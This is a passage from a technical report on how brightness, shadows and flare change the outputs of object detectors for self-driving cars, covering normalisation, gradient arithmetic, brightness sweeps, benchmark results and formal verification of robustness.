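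Fixed statistics therefore cancel neither gain nor offset. They can even create the bias problem in a filter that has no bias. Suppose such a filter's response is 2.0, the stored mean is 1.6 and the stored spread is 0.5. The normalised feature is (2.0 − 1.6) / 0.5 = 0.8. If the image dims by 20%, the response falls to 1.6 and the feature to (1.6 − 1.6) / 0.5 = 0. If the layer instead calculated the statistics from the dimmed image, the mean would fall to 1.28 and the spread to 0.4, so the feature would stay at (1.6 − 1.28) / 0.4 = 0.8.

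Normalising each image by its own mean and spread before it enters the network exactly cancels a uniform gain and offset. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, extend this idea to networks that turn one image into another. Their method normalises the input, runs the network, then restores the original brightness and contrast to the output. They prove that every image-to-image function whose output changes by the same gain and offset as its input can be written in this form. They tested the method on removing noise from images, not on object detection. A detector would need only the first step, since its boxes should stay where they are when the light changes.

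Normalisation cancels a change in light only if the whole image changes in the same way. Suppose an image has a mean of 100 and a spread of 50, and a pedestrian's coat has a value of 80. Normalisation changes the coat's value to −0.40. If oncoming headlights raise the mean to 120 and the spread to 70, the coat's normalised value becomes −0.57, even though the light on the coat is unchanged. Normalising over small neighbourhoods limits this effect, and *ALCN* (2020) trains a second network to choose the local normalisation for each image.

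In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (2021), Lengyel, Garg and colleagues measured how a change in light affects the feature values inside a network. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with batch normalisation, on computer-generated pictures of ten kinds of object in normal light. Then they rendered the same kinds of object in dimmer light and compared the average feature values. These averages shifted in every layer they examined, and accuracy fell quickly as the light moved away from the training conditions.

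On real photographs, the same type of network classified 80% of daytime images correctly but only 48% of night images, even though it had been trained with random changes in brightness and contrast. Calculating the normalisation statistics from each batch of test images raised night accuracy to about 56%. An edge filter that divides each edge by the local brightness raised it to about 60%. Both corrections left most of the loss, probably because night images also differ in noise, colour and the pattern of light. These results are for classifying whole images, and a detector must also find and outline the object.

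*Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (2024) examines how far to replace the stored statistics in self-driving detectors. The best setting was about 100,000 times larger in low light than in snow, and it changed in opposite directions in the early and late layers. Applying the same correction to every layer may therefore do more harm than good.

### Ordinary light compared with an attack

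The gradient summarises the combined effect of thousands of filters, which is too complicated to follow by hand. For each pixel, the gradient dᵢ is how much the logit changes when that pixel becomes one level brighter. The procedure that trains neural networks can compute all the gradients for one object in a single backward pass.

For small changes, the effects of the pixels simply add up. If every pixel becomes b levels brighter, the logit changes by approximately

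b · Σdᵢ.

An attacker who may change each pixel by up to b levels can do far more. By darkening the pixels with positive gradients and brightening those with negative ones, the attacker makes every pixel lower the logit. The total fall is approximately

b · Σ|dᵢ|.

If an object covers 10,000 pixels, and the logit's gradient at each pixel has a size of 0.001 and a random sign, an attacker who chooses whether to brighten or darken each pixel can move the logit by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 per brightness level. A uniform shift changes every pixel in the same direction, so most of the positive and negative terms cancel. A sum of 10,000 random signs typically has a size of about √10,000 = 100, so the uniform shift moves the logit by about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 per level, a hundredth as much as the attack.

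Ordinary light makes up for some of this by changing pixels much more. Attack studies usually limit the change to a few levels per pixel so that people won't notice it, whereas clouds and shadows can change an image by tens of levels. Ten levels of uniform brightening would typically move the logit by 1.0. A drop of that size would lower a confidence of 0.55 to 0.31, but for about half of all objects the logit would rise instead. If the sums follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 per level, ten levels would remove about 42% of the objects that start at 0.55 and about one in 600 of those at 0.95.

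These results depend heavily on the assumption of random signs. If the gradients agree within blocks of 10 by 10 pixels and only the blocks have random signs, each level of uniform brightening typically moves the logit by 1.0, ten times as much as before, while an attacker can still move it by 10 per level. If the filters cancel offsets well, the uniform shift may have almost no effect. The formulas are also approximations, and a predicted fall of 10 in the logit is well outside the range where they are reliable, because a shift of ten levels can switch features on or off and so change the gradients.

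Shadows and flare change only part of an image, which can make them more damaging than a uniform shift. If the logit's gradients sum to +0.2 per level over a pedestrian's upper body and −0.2 over the legs, a uniform shift has no effect because the two cancel. But a shadow that darkens only the upper body by ten levels lowers the logit by 2.0, which reduces a confidence of 0.85 to 0.43. This may explain why Ma and colleagues found that detection scores changed with the position of lens flare. A gain g changes bright pixels by more levels than dark ones, so its effect on the logit is approximately (g − 1) · Σxᵢdᵢ, where xᵢ is the value of pixel i and dᵢ is the logit's gradient with respect to that pixel.

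*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) provides a way to check such assumptions. Any image change can be broken down into wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to fine stripes. The paper proves that breaking down the gradients in the same way gives the network's sensitivity to each pattern. In tests on image classifiers, this sensitivity depended on the training images, the training method and the design of the network. A uniform shift is the pattern with zero frequency, and the network's sensitivity to it is proportional to Σdᵢ, but the published measure leaves out this term. The comparison of 0.1 with 10 is therefore derived from assumed gradients, and an engineer who wants the true ratio for a particular detector has to calculate both sums for it.

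The gradient comparison also shows how evidence about attacks can help a safety assessor. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to b levels can also shift the whole image uniformly by up to b levels. A proof that no attack within this limit can make the detector miss an object would therefore also cover every uniform shift of up to b levels.

### Training images and borderline objects

Training sets the filter weights, biases and stored statistics to suit the training images. If those images cover a narrow range of light, training does not penalize a bias that removes an important feature when the light is just outside that range.

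Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026), in *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, give an example of how narrow this range can be. They photographed workshop tools under uniform lighting and added altered copies to the training images, with brightness scaled only to between 75% and 120%. Their robustness tests used 10% to 50% and 200% to 400%, all outside that range. Adding brightened images to the training set may widen the range that a detector tolerates. Pettersen and Zhu's cone detector for a racing car tolerated the whole range of artificial brightening after extra training that included brightened images, but that training also added weather effects and more cones.

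In *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms*, Wu and Tsotsos (2017) changed real light instead of editing images. They photographed five household objects at seven light levels, with 64 combinations of shutter speed and camera gain at each, and ran four detection methods on the 2,240 images. As the room became brighter, performance generally rose to a peak and then fell. The best camera settings differed between the methods, and Wu and Tsotsos suggested that an uneven mix of camera settings in the training images might be one cause. *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019) uses the same data and concludes that performance in one combination of light and settings does not easily carry over to another. The methods are long out of date, but if training had adapted them to typical photographs, one would expect performance to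 peak at intermediate brightness.

Detectors are more likely to miss small and distant objects when the light changes, because fewer features support them. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian only if the pedestrian's features add up to at least 1.2. A nearby pedestrian activates 30 features of 0.4 each, for a total of 12, while a distant one activates only 4, for a total of 1.6. If a 10% dimming halves every feature, as in the earlier filter example, the totals fall to 6 and 0.8, and the detector misses the distant pedestrian. Real networks combine features in more complicated ways and can learn to give distant objects extra weight, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

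*VATLD* (2020), which describes a tool for inspecting traffic-light detectors, reports a similar pattern. Experts who used the tool found that one detector was least robust for dark, ambiguous traffic lights. In the original scenes, these were often far away, in the shadow of a building or tree, or partly hidden. The robustness score came from deliberately chosen changes, so this is indirect evidence about ordinary light, but these are the objects one would expect from the threshold argument.

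### When duplicate removal deletes a confident detection

Duplicate removal can delete a detection even when its confidence score is high. For example, two pedestrians might stand close together, each with a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, the second box 14 pixels to the right of the first. The overlap is 0.48. If the software deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one by more than 0.5, it keeps both. A slight brightness shift then moves one edge of the second person's outline, and the predicted box moves one pixel left, to 13 pixels from the first. The overlap is now 0.51, so the software deletes the box with the lower score, even if that score is 0.90.

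A change in the order of the scores can have the same result. Suppose a candidate box around both people scores 0.58, while their individual boxes score 0.62 and 0.60. One of the individual boxes removes the joint box, and the planning software receives two pedestrians. If the scores shift to 0.60 for the joint box and 0.59 and 0.57 for the individual ones, the joint box comes first and removes both others, leaving one detection for two people. The vehicle would probably still brake for the pair, but it would lose track of one person if they walked apart before the next correct detection.

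Lowering the threshold does not help in either case. Taylor and colleagues note that the software works through the boxes in order of score, so it removes the same boxes at any lower threshold. Detectors that need no duplicate removal, such as YOLO26 with its default output branch, avoid this failure. The examples follow from the rules of the procedure, but finding out how often slight changes in light cause such deletions on real roads requires recordings.

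### Why a stronger shift can bring the object back

A detector that loses an object at a 10% brightening may detect it again at 20%, because the network's features switch on at different brightness levels, and some count against the object while others count in its favour.

Suppose two filters produce features P and Q. P might respond to bright, empty background and Q to the outline of a pale coat. Both filters have a weighted sum of 2.0 in the original image, with biases of −2.1 for P and −2.3 for Q, so both features are zero at first. The logit is 0.20 − 3P + 8Q.

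| Gain | Feature P | Feature Q | Logit | Confidence | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.55 | Found |
| 1.10 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.10 | 0.48 | Missed |
| 1.15 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.40 | 0.40 | Missed |
| 1.20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.52 | Found |
| 1.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Found |

A test at brightness gains of 1.00 and 1.25 would pass at both and miss the failure between them. On a real road, the detector would lose the object and then detect it again as a cloud moved away from the sun.

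This affects how engineers search for the weakest shift that causes a failure. Pettersen and Zhu point out that a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range, would be faster than small steps if failures were monotonic, meaning that an output that changes at one strength stays changed at every greater strength. They write that it is unclear whether detectors behave this way, and they used steps of 0.025. In the example above, an engineer whose binary search began with a pass at 1.25 might conclude that every smaller gain was safe.

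Detection accuracy averaged over many objects usually falls steadily as images get worse. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the mAP of three YOLO versions and a transformer detector on COCO declined as most kinds of image damage became more severe. But averages can hide cases where a detector misses an object after a small brightness shift and finds it again after a larger one. Even when the benchmark curve is smooth, intermediate brightness levels still need to be tested for a single pedestrian.

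### Do modern detectors ignore brightness?

The problem may be smaller than this suggests. Modern detectors have trained on large numbers of photographs in many kinds of light, often with random brightness changes added, and should have learned to ignore such changes. Two experiments provide good evidence for this. In the experiment by Pettersen and Zhu, average confidence hardly changed over most of the brightening, darkening, flare and shadow ranges, and under darkening it stayed high until about 90 to 95% of full strength. In *PaniCar*'s recordings of a car five metres away, four older detectors kept a high confidence at all light levels when the car's emergency lights were off.

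A detector usually produces several candidate boxes for an object, and it misses the object only if every usable box is removed or scores below the threshold. But the boxes draw on nearly the same pixels, so their scores tend to fall together.

The objection is right for many clear, high-confidence objects. This is consistent with the threshold argument, since an object with a confidence of 0.95 can lose a whole unit of logit and still pass the threshold easily. But Pettersen and Zhu recorded only the best-recognised object in each image, and *PaniCar* used a whole car at close range, so neither result covers a half-hidden child at 60 metres with a confidence of 0.55. Average confidence can also stay stable while outputs change in individual images, as happened under brightening for three of Pettersen and Zhu's four detectors.

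The useful figure for a safety assessor is the share of real pedestrians whose scores are close to the threshold, grouped by distance and by how much of the person is visible. Two detectors with the same recall may differ widely in this share. With a threshold of 0.50, a fall of one unit in every logit would remove the detections that scored between 0.50 and 0.73, which could be 2% of detected pedestrians for one detector and 30% for the other.

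The studies described here measure separate steps in the process, such as shifted features, changed scores or lost accuracy. To test the whole process on a particular detector, an engineer can take pairs of recorded frames in which a detection disappears as the light changes, and save the candidate boxes before the threshold and duplicate removal. If a good box is still present but has a lower score, the engineer can multiply the brightness change at each pixel by the gradient of the box's logit with respect to that pixel, then add up the results. A sum close to the actual change in the logit supports the brightness explanation. If the two differ, features may have switched on or off between the frames, which the engineer can check by repeating the calculation in smaller brightness increments. The next causes to examine are noise, motion blur and the object's own movement.

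## Measuring how much brightness change a detector tolerates

Checking gradients can explain why a detector missed one particular object, but judging the detector as a whole requires knowing how large a brightness shift it tolerates across many scenes. An engineer can measure this with a brightness sweep, which involves editing the brightness of each test image in small steps, running the detector on every version, and recording the smallest change that alters the result. Published tests of this kind report anything from almost no effect to severe losses. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how far the experimenters changed the images and what they counted as a failure.

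### The sweep, step by step

1. Choose images that represent the operational design domain, with labelled objects of every relevant class at a range of distances.
2. Fix the detector's version, image size, detection threshold and duplicate-removal setting. Run it on the unedited images and save every box.
3. Brighten each image by one small step. Always start from the original, because repeated editing adds up rounding and saturation errors.
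4. Run the detector on the edited image and compare its output with the saved output.
5. Continue until the output changes or the scale ends, and record the strength.
6. Do the same for darkening, shadows and the other entries in the specification.

Pettersen and Zhu turn this procedure into a measure of robustness. They write M(x) for the detector's output on image x, which consists of one class and one box, and φ(x, i) for the same image after an edit of strength i, where i runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the strongest edit). Two outputs count as the same if the classes match and the boxes overlap by more than a tolerance δ. The first failure coefficient is the lowest strength at which the output differs:

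FFC(x) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) differs from M(x) }

The average first failure coefficient over a test set T is

AFFC = (1 / |T|) · Σ FFC(x).

If a detector detects a car at every strength from 0.025 to 0.225 but misses it at 0.25, the coefficient is 0.25, and the true limit is between 0.225 and 0.25. An image whose output never changes gets a coefficient of 1, the same as an image whose output changes only at the last step. The average therefore depends on where the scale ends, which the developers of the editing software chose. The published algorithm adds up step numbers, so its result needs to be multiplied by the step size.

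### Results for four detectors

In their first experiment, Pettersen and Zhu used 60 dashboard-camera frames and 40 COCO images. They edited each image with Automold, an open-source library that adds weather and lighting effects to road images. They applied brightening, darkening, shadow, sun flare, fog, rain and snow, varying each effect's coefficient in steps of 0.025. A desktop computer ran the four detectors in under 11 hours, so a sweep of this size takes little compute. The table gives the average first failure coefficient for the four lighting effects, with the standard deviation across images in brackets.

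| Effect | Detectron2 | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s | Faster R-CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightening | 0.165 (0.278) | 0.240 (0.315) | 0.250 (0.287) | 1.000 (0.000) |
| Darkening | 0.885 (0.275) | 0.886 (0.244) | 0.905 (0.242) | 0.988 (0.015) |
| Shadow | 0.104 (0.160) | 0.202 (0.253) | 0.195 (0.211) | 0.512 (0.038) |
| Sun flare | 0.545 (0.367) | 0.504 (0.293) | 0.527 (0.255) | 0.844 (0.136) |

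The Faster R-CNN column looks odd because the detector's output did not change in any of the 100 images at any level of brightening. Detectron2 is Meta's open-source library of detectors, and it includes versions of Faster R-CNN. If Pettersen and Zhu used one of those for their Detectron2 test, the best and worst results in the table come from closely related detectors, and the difference probably lies in training, settings or the way the test picked a box. A faulty test could also produce a perfect score, for example if the edited images never reached the detector. An assessor who gets such a result should look at the edited images and check that the confidence scores changed at all.

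For Faster R-CNN, the standard deviation of the shadow result is only 0.038, so the output changed at about half shadow strength in nearly every image. It seems unlikely that 100 different scenes would reach their limit together unless the software's shadow changes abruptly at that point. Pettersen and Zhu found similar jumps in the rain and snow effects, where the confidence of all four detectors dropped at the same strengths, and they blamed the editing software.

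### A changed output is not always a missed object

The experiment followed only the best-recognised object in each image, so it could record a failure even when the detector had lost no objects. Suppose an image contains two cars with confidence scores of 0.91 and 0.90, and a slight brightening changes the scores to 0.90 and 0.91. The detector still reports both cars, but the best-recognised object is now the other car, whose box is somewhere else, so the sweep records a first failure. The same can happen with a single car if the detector puts several boxes on it, as Faster R-CNN did in one of the experiment's images.

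The result also depends on the tolerance δ, which Pettersen and Zhu do not state. If a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and it moves sideways by 2 pixels, the old and new boxes overlap by 0.90. This counts as a failure with a tolerance of 0.95 but not with 0.5. The shift is too small to change how planning software would brake.

The method can also err in the other direction. If a nearby car has a score of 0.97 and a pedestrian has 0.53, the detector may lose the pedestrian at the first step while the car's box stays in place through the last. The coefficient for that image would still be 1. So neither low nor high coefficients in this experiment prove whether detectors missed objects.

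### Why darkening looked harmless

Three of the detectors tolerated much more darkening than brightening. Swaps between two similar objects probably don't explain this, because mild darkening should reorder close scores about as often as mild brightening.

The two scales may cover very different ranges. A common design multiplies each pixel's lightness by 1 + i to brighten and by 1 − i to darken, and an engineer can check Automold's open code to see whether it does this. If so, full darkening would give a black image, but full brightening would only double the lightness. A brightening of 0.25 would multiply lightness by 1.25, and a darkening of 0.90 would multiply it by 0.10. The detectors would then have tolerated a tenfold reduction in lightness but not a 25% increase, so the real asymmetry would be larger than the coefficients suggest.

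Saturation is a plausible reason. With a gain of 1.25, every pixel value above 204 becomes 255, which in a daytime road scene can affect sky, pale cars and sunlit walls. A gain of 0.10 compresses the image to about 26 levels without making the brightest areas identical. A pedestrian at 120 in front of a wall at 100 becomes 12 against 10, so the pedestrian is dim but still has an outline. In a real dark image, noise would hide such a small difference, but the edited image has almost no noise.

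This explanation is incomplete. By the filter arithmetic in the previous section, dimming alone can switch features off, so we might expect these detectors to fail long before a tenfold reduction. They didn't, which suggests that the best-recognised objects have plenty of margin, or that the networks learned to cope with dim images during training. Neither reason necessarily applies to a faint object.

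Artificial darkening can overestimate the loss in detection performance as well as underestimate it. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) compares ordinary cameras with event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete frames. For the ordinary camera, average precision in real low light was 54% of its value in good light. Artificially darkening the same scenes produced a larger loss, probably because the real camera could lengthen its exposure further than the simulation allowed and because real nights contain lamps and headlights. According to the study, artificial darkening confirms the direction of the effect but not its size.

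In *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms*, Wu and Tsotsos changed the camera's settings under real light instead of using editing software. At each light level, every detection method worked with only some combinations of shutter speed and gain. An older method that used hand-designed edge features tolerated a wider range than the neural network R-CNN. A manufacturer could repeat the experiment with a production camera and a current detector.

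### Why the average is not a safe limit

Pettersen and Zhu suggest reading a safe operating limit from the average first failure coefficient, but many images fail below that average. Faster R-CNN averaged 0.70 in fog, and they infer that relying on the detector becomes dangerous above 70% fog strength. If the coefficients are roughly normally distributed with the reported standard deviation of 0.184, half of the images fail below 0.70 and about one in six below 0.52.

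For brightening, the problem is worse. Suppose 75 images fail at 0.10 and 25 fail at 0.70. The average is

(75 × 0.10 + 25 × 0.70) / 100 = 0.25.

An engineer who took 0.25 as the limit would approve a brightness shift at which three quarters of the images had already failed. The standard deviation in this invented example is 0.26, and the real results for YOLOv11s were at least as spread out, with an average of 0.250 and a standard deviation of 0.287. A coefficient can't be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the average implies a lopsided distribution, in which many images fail at small coefficients and a few tolerate much larger ones.

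Pettersen and Zhu recognise this and propose combining the average with the standard deviation. For brightening, subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives no usable limit, because 0.250 − 0.287 is below zero. A low percentile is easier to interpret. The 5th percentile is the strength at which 5% of the images have failed, which is 0.10 in the example. An assessor should ask for the 1st or 5th percentile, the lowest value in the set, and the images behind the lowest values. Those images often share a feature, such as a pale object against a bright sky.

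Estimating a low percentile requires many images. If a detector has no failures in n independent scenes, the assessor can be 95% confident that the true share of failing scenes is below p, where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Scenes needed, all passed |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 5% of scenes fail | 59 |
| Fewer than 1% fail | 299 |
| Fewer than 0.1% fail | 2,995 |

Even though Faster R-CNN passed all 100 scenes under brightening, its true failure rate could still be nearly 3%. This calculation assumes that the scenes are a random sample from the roads where the vehicle will drive. Thirty frames of the same street provide little more evidence than one scene.

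The strength of a brightness change also needs a physical meaning. Pettersen and Zhu point out that a fog strength is useful only once someone has mapped it to visibility in metres. Likewise, an engineer should report the brightness gain and convert it to a change in light. With the common 1/2.2 tone curve, multiplying the final pixel values by 1.10 corresponds to about 23% more light, and a cloud moving off the sun can easily add more than that.

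### Counting lost objects by size and distance

A better sweep tracks every labelled object instead of one box per image. An object counts as lost if the detector found it in the unedited image but, in the edited one, outputs no box of the right class that scores above the detection threshold and overlaps the object sufficiently. The log should record whether the box is missing, shifted or assigned the wrong class, since a vehicle will probably still brake for a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist.

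Brightness tolerance should be reported separately for objects of different sizes. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* estimates how several properties affect an object's chance of detection, and box size has the largest effect for every detector. A change of one standard deviation in size shifts the log-odds of detection by 1.7 to 1.9, compared with 0.30 for brightness with an ordinary camera. If an object has an 80% chance of detection, the lower of the two size effects would reduce that to about 42%, while the brightness effect would reduce it to about 75%. A test set full of large, nearby cars can therefore make almost any detector look tolerant of brightness changes.

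The following invented results for pedestrians show a useful format. The engineer sweeps the gain from 1.00 to 1.50 in steps of 0.02.

| Distance | Found in unedited images | Lost at some gain up to 1.10 | Lost at some gain up to 1.50 | 5th percentile of first loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20 m | 400 | 2 (0.5%) | 12 (3%) | Above 1.50 |
| 20 to 40 m | 300 | 9 (3%) | 45 (15%) | 1.16 |
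| Over 40 m | 150 | 21 (14%) | 60 (40%) | 1.04 |
| All | 850 | 32 (4%) | 117 (14%) | 1.14 |

At gains up to 1.10, the detector loses 4% of pedestrians overall but 14% of distant ones. Whether this matters depends on the car's speed, because a car at 30 km/h has time to detect a distant person again, but a car at 100 km/h may not. The table leaves out pedestrians the detector missed from the start, so the report needs a separate figure for ordinary recall.

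### Why a faster search can miss the first failure

A sweep in steps of 0.025 needs up to 40 runs per image, while a binary search needs only five or six. But binary search is reliable only if failure is monotonic, and a detector that misses an object at one strength may detect it again at a greater one.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian at strengths from 0.10 to 0.175, detects the person again above that range, and misses the person at every strength from 0.70 up. A binary search first tests 0.5, where the detector detects the pedestrian, and so rules out all lower strengths. It then tests 0.75 (missed), 0.625 (detected), 0.6875 (detected) and 0.719 (missed), and puts the limit at about 0.70. The step-by-step search finds the failure at 0.10 on its fourth run. Although binary search is supposed to be faster, here it takes one more run and overstates the tolerance sevenfold.

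Binary search is still useful once the small steps have found a failure. If the output is unchanged at 0.075 but changed at 0.10, a few more runs between these values narrow down where the change occurs.

Pettersen and Zhu's algorithm stops at the first change, so their experiment could not show whether a detector that fails at one strength also fails at all greater strengths. Testing every image at every strength on the scale would answer this for those images and strengths. They had already generated all the edited images, so this would have required only more running time for the detector. The full results would also show how wide each failing range is, which helps an assessor judge the step size. If many failures last for only one or two steps, others probably fall between steps, and the engineer should use smaller steps. However small the steps, a sweep checks only the strengths it includes,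 and only a formal proof can cover every value in between.

### Tests at fixed brightness levels

Most published robustness tests use a few fixed levels instead of a sweep. The best-known example for object detection comes from Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They adapted a set of 15 image changes from earlier work on classifiers, including brightness, contrast, several kinds of noise and blur, fog and snow. Each has five levels of severity. Their main score, mean performance under corruption, is the average over all 75 combinations:

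mPC = (1/15) · Σ over changes [ (1/5) · Σ over levels P ],

where P is the detector's average precision for one change at one level. Dividing mPC by the precision on clean images gives the relative performance.

Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean performance on the PASCAL VOC photographs, 50% on COCO and 33% on the Cityscapes street scenes, where its score fell from 36.4 to 12.2. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects. These detectors are old, but researchers still use the image changes. In 2026, *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* applied them to recent YOLO versions.

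The combined score is a poor measure of brightness tolerance, because brightness contributes one fifteenth of it. A detector that scored 36 on the other 14 changes and 0 at every brightness level would still have an mPC of 33.6. The relative score can also mislead. On COCO, a Faster R-CNN with a larger network kept 57% of its performance and one with a smaller network kept 50%, but both lost about 18 points. An assessor should ask for the separate brightness results. The assessor should also ask how the detector was trained, because Michaelis and colleagues intended the 15 changes as a test of unfamiliar conditions, and brightness changes are not unfamiliar to a detector trained on brightened images.

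Ceccarelli and Secci tested brightness on its own and used stronger changes. They ran four single-camera detectors on 480 street images from the KITTI driving dataset and two stereo detectors on 500, and measured average precision for cars, requiring an overlap of 0.7. On clean images, all six scored between 86% and 90%. Large brightness changes lowered precision sharply, which is unsurprising at the upper levels because a gain of 4.5 turns every pixel value of 57 or more white. The stereo detectors also lost precision, even though only one of their two cameras had the wrong brightness. Simulated lens flare, which often covered only a small part of the image, lowered the stereo detectors' scores by at most 13 points. Among the single-camera detectors, it lowered FastBox from 87% to 60% and SqueezeDet+ from 89% to 57%.

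Some of Ceccarelli and Secci's "failures" slightly improved the scores. Simulated dirt raised FastBox from 86.6% to 87.3%, and a light blur raised one stereo detector from 89.7% to 91.8%. They treat most of these differences as random fluctuation. If a score can move by a point or two for no important reason, we can't use it to tell whether a slight brightness shift made the detector miss a handful of pedestrians.

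In *Performance Evaluation of Visual Object Detection Models of Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Lu, 2025), a study from Tongji University, brightness changes appeared almost harmless. Lu trained YOLO11x on KITTI and tested it on the original images and seven edited copies of the set. The brightness copy used gains between 0.3 and 2.0, pooled into one result. The table shows recall for five of the eight sets.

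| Image set | All objects | Cars | Pedestrians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.400 | 0.476 | 0.124 |
| Brightness | 0.383 | 0.460 | 0.109 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.273 | 0.332 | 0.080 |
| Motion blur | 0.112 | 0.149 | 0.009 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.007 |

Recall on unedited images is low mainly because of the scoring. Lu required an overlap of 0.8, far stricter than the usual 0.5. At 0.5, the same detector had a mean average precision of 98.8% on its validation images. Strict scoring penalises motion blur more heavily than brightness changes, because blur moves an object's edges and brightness changes generally don't. If a 15-pixel blur stretches a pedestrian from 40 to 55 pixels wide, a box that exactly fits the smeared figure overlaps the true box by only 0.73 and counts as a miss. The ranking of the disturbances might hold with a looser rule, but the gaps between them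 would probably shrink.

Pooling the images also hides how recall varies with gain. Overall recall fell by 1.7 points. If Lu drew the gains evenly from the range, about 29% of the images had a gain above 1.5. If those images also accounted for the whole loss, their recall fell by nearly 6 points. Even in the pooled result, the detector lost 12% of its correct pedestrian detections, compared with 3.5% of its correct car detections.

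### How the results fit together

The tests changed brightness by different amounts and counted different events.

| Study | Brightness change | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pettersen and Zhu | Steps of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 | First change in the best-recognised object | Three of four detectors changed at an average brightening of 0.17 to 0.25 |
| Michaelis and colleagues | Five levels, as one of 15 changes | Average precision over all changes | 36.4 to 12.2 on street scenes |
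| Ceccarelli and Secci | Ten gains from 0 to 15 | Average precision for cars | Drastic loss after large changes |
| Lu | Gains from 0.3 to 2.0, pooled | Recall at an overlap of 0.8 | 0.400 to 0.383 |

A single detector could produce all the brightness results. For example, it might find 400 of the 1,000 objects in a set of 100 images with 10 objects each. At a gain of 1.25, it misses 40 of those 400 but finds 23 others, for a total of 383. Recall falls only from 0.400 to 0.383, as in Lu's test, even though the detector has lost one in ten of the objects it originally found. If some of those 40 were the best-recognised objects in their images, a sweep would record early failures. A sweep also tests each image at many brightness levels, so the image has more opportunities to fail than in a test at one fixed level. At a gain of 7.5, every pixel value of 34 or more becomes white, and the detector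 finds almost nothing.

Lu's comparison also treats brightness and noise as separate disturbances, but in a camera they occur together, because automatic exposure raises the gain and lengthens the exposure as light fades. In *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, an object's speed affected an ordinary camera's detections twice as strongly as brightness did, and detection in low light fell steadily as speed increased. A detector that passes a brightness sweep on clean, sharp images may therefore still fail at dusk because the camera adds noise and blur when it corrects the brightness.

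## Proving that no brightness change within a range removes an object

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning about a network's weights to check whether any brightness change within a range would make the detector lose an object. For example, if a detector finds a pedestrian in an image, an assessor can use it to cover every offset between −5 and +5 levels, including values between the steps of a brightness sweep.

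*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of the problem, in which an engineer gives a verification tool the network, the set of allowed inputs and a description of the bad output. For the pedestrian example, the allowed inputs are all versions of the image with a brightness offset of up to 5 levels, and the bad output is one with no usable box for the pedestrian above the detection threshold. The tool may find an allowed input that produces the bad output, which the engineer can check by running the network on it. It may instead prove that no such input exists, or run out of time and leave the question open.

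### Bounds for one filter and one ReLU

Verification tools commonly calculate a lower and an upper bound for each number the network computes, layer by layer. For example, a filter might multiply one pixel by 2 and its neighbour by −1, then add a bias of −100. If the pixel values are 100 and 90, the response is 200 − 90 − 100 = 10. A ReLU leaves this value, h, at 10, and a final layer invented for this example calculates the logit as 0.1h − 0.3 = 0.7. A confidence threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, so the detector reports the object if the logit is at least 0.

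An offset b changes both pixels equally, so the response is 2(100 + b) − (90 + b) − 100 = 10 + b. For offsets from −5 to +5, it stays between 5 and 15. The logit is therefore never below 0.2, which proves that no offset in the range removes the object.

Simple interval arithmetic ignores the link between the two pixels and treats them as separate numbers, one between 95 and 105 and the other between 85 and 95.

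| Calculation | Filter response | After the ReLU | Logit | Proof? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same offset for both pixels | 5 to 15 | 5 to 15 | 0.2 to 1.2 | Yes |
| Each pixel separately | −5 to 25 | 0 to 25 | −0.3 to 2.2 | No |

The separate calculation allows the first pixel to darken while the second brightens, which no offset can produce. Its failure means only that the bounds are too loose to rule out the detector missing the object.

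Splitting the range tightens the bounds. If the engineer divides the range of offsets into eight equal pieces and repeats the separate calculation for each, the lowest response is 3.75 and the lowest logit is 0.075, so the proof succeeds. Splitting works well when only one number varies. If every pixel of a 32 by 32 image could vary independently, halving each pixel's range once would produce 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations.

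When only one number varies, an exact answer is often possible. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, show that the output of a ReLU network along a line of inputs is made up of straight pieces, and give a procedure for finding where each piece ends. Changing either the offset or the gain moves an image along such a line, at least until pixels saturate. The lowest logit on that line must be at the end of a piece.

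In the earlier example with features P and Q, a detector lost an object at a gain of 1.10 and found it again at 1.20. The pieces in this example end at gains of 1.05 and 1.15. The logit is 0.20 at a gain of 1.00, 0.20 at 1.05, −0.40 at 1.15 and 0.60 at 1.25. Joining these points with straight lines shows that the detector misses the object at every gain between about 1.08 and 1.19.

According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, the procedure often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. They applied it to a network for aircraft collision avoidance and found a range of distances, missed by evenly spaced samples, where the output was "strong left". The exact method requires activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, so it does not directly cover the many recent detectors that use smooth activation functions.

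### Brightness and contrast in a runway classifier

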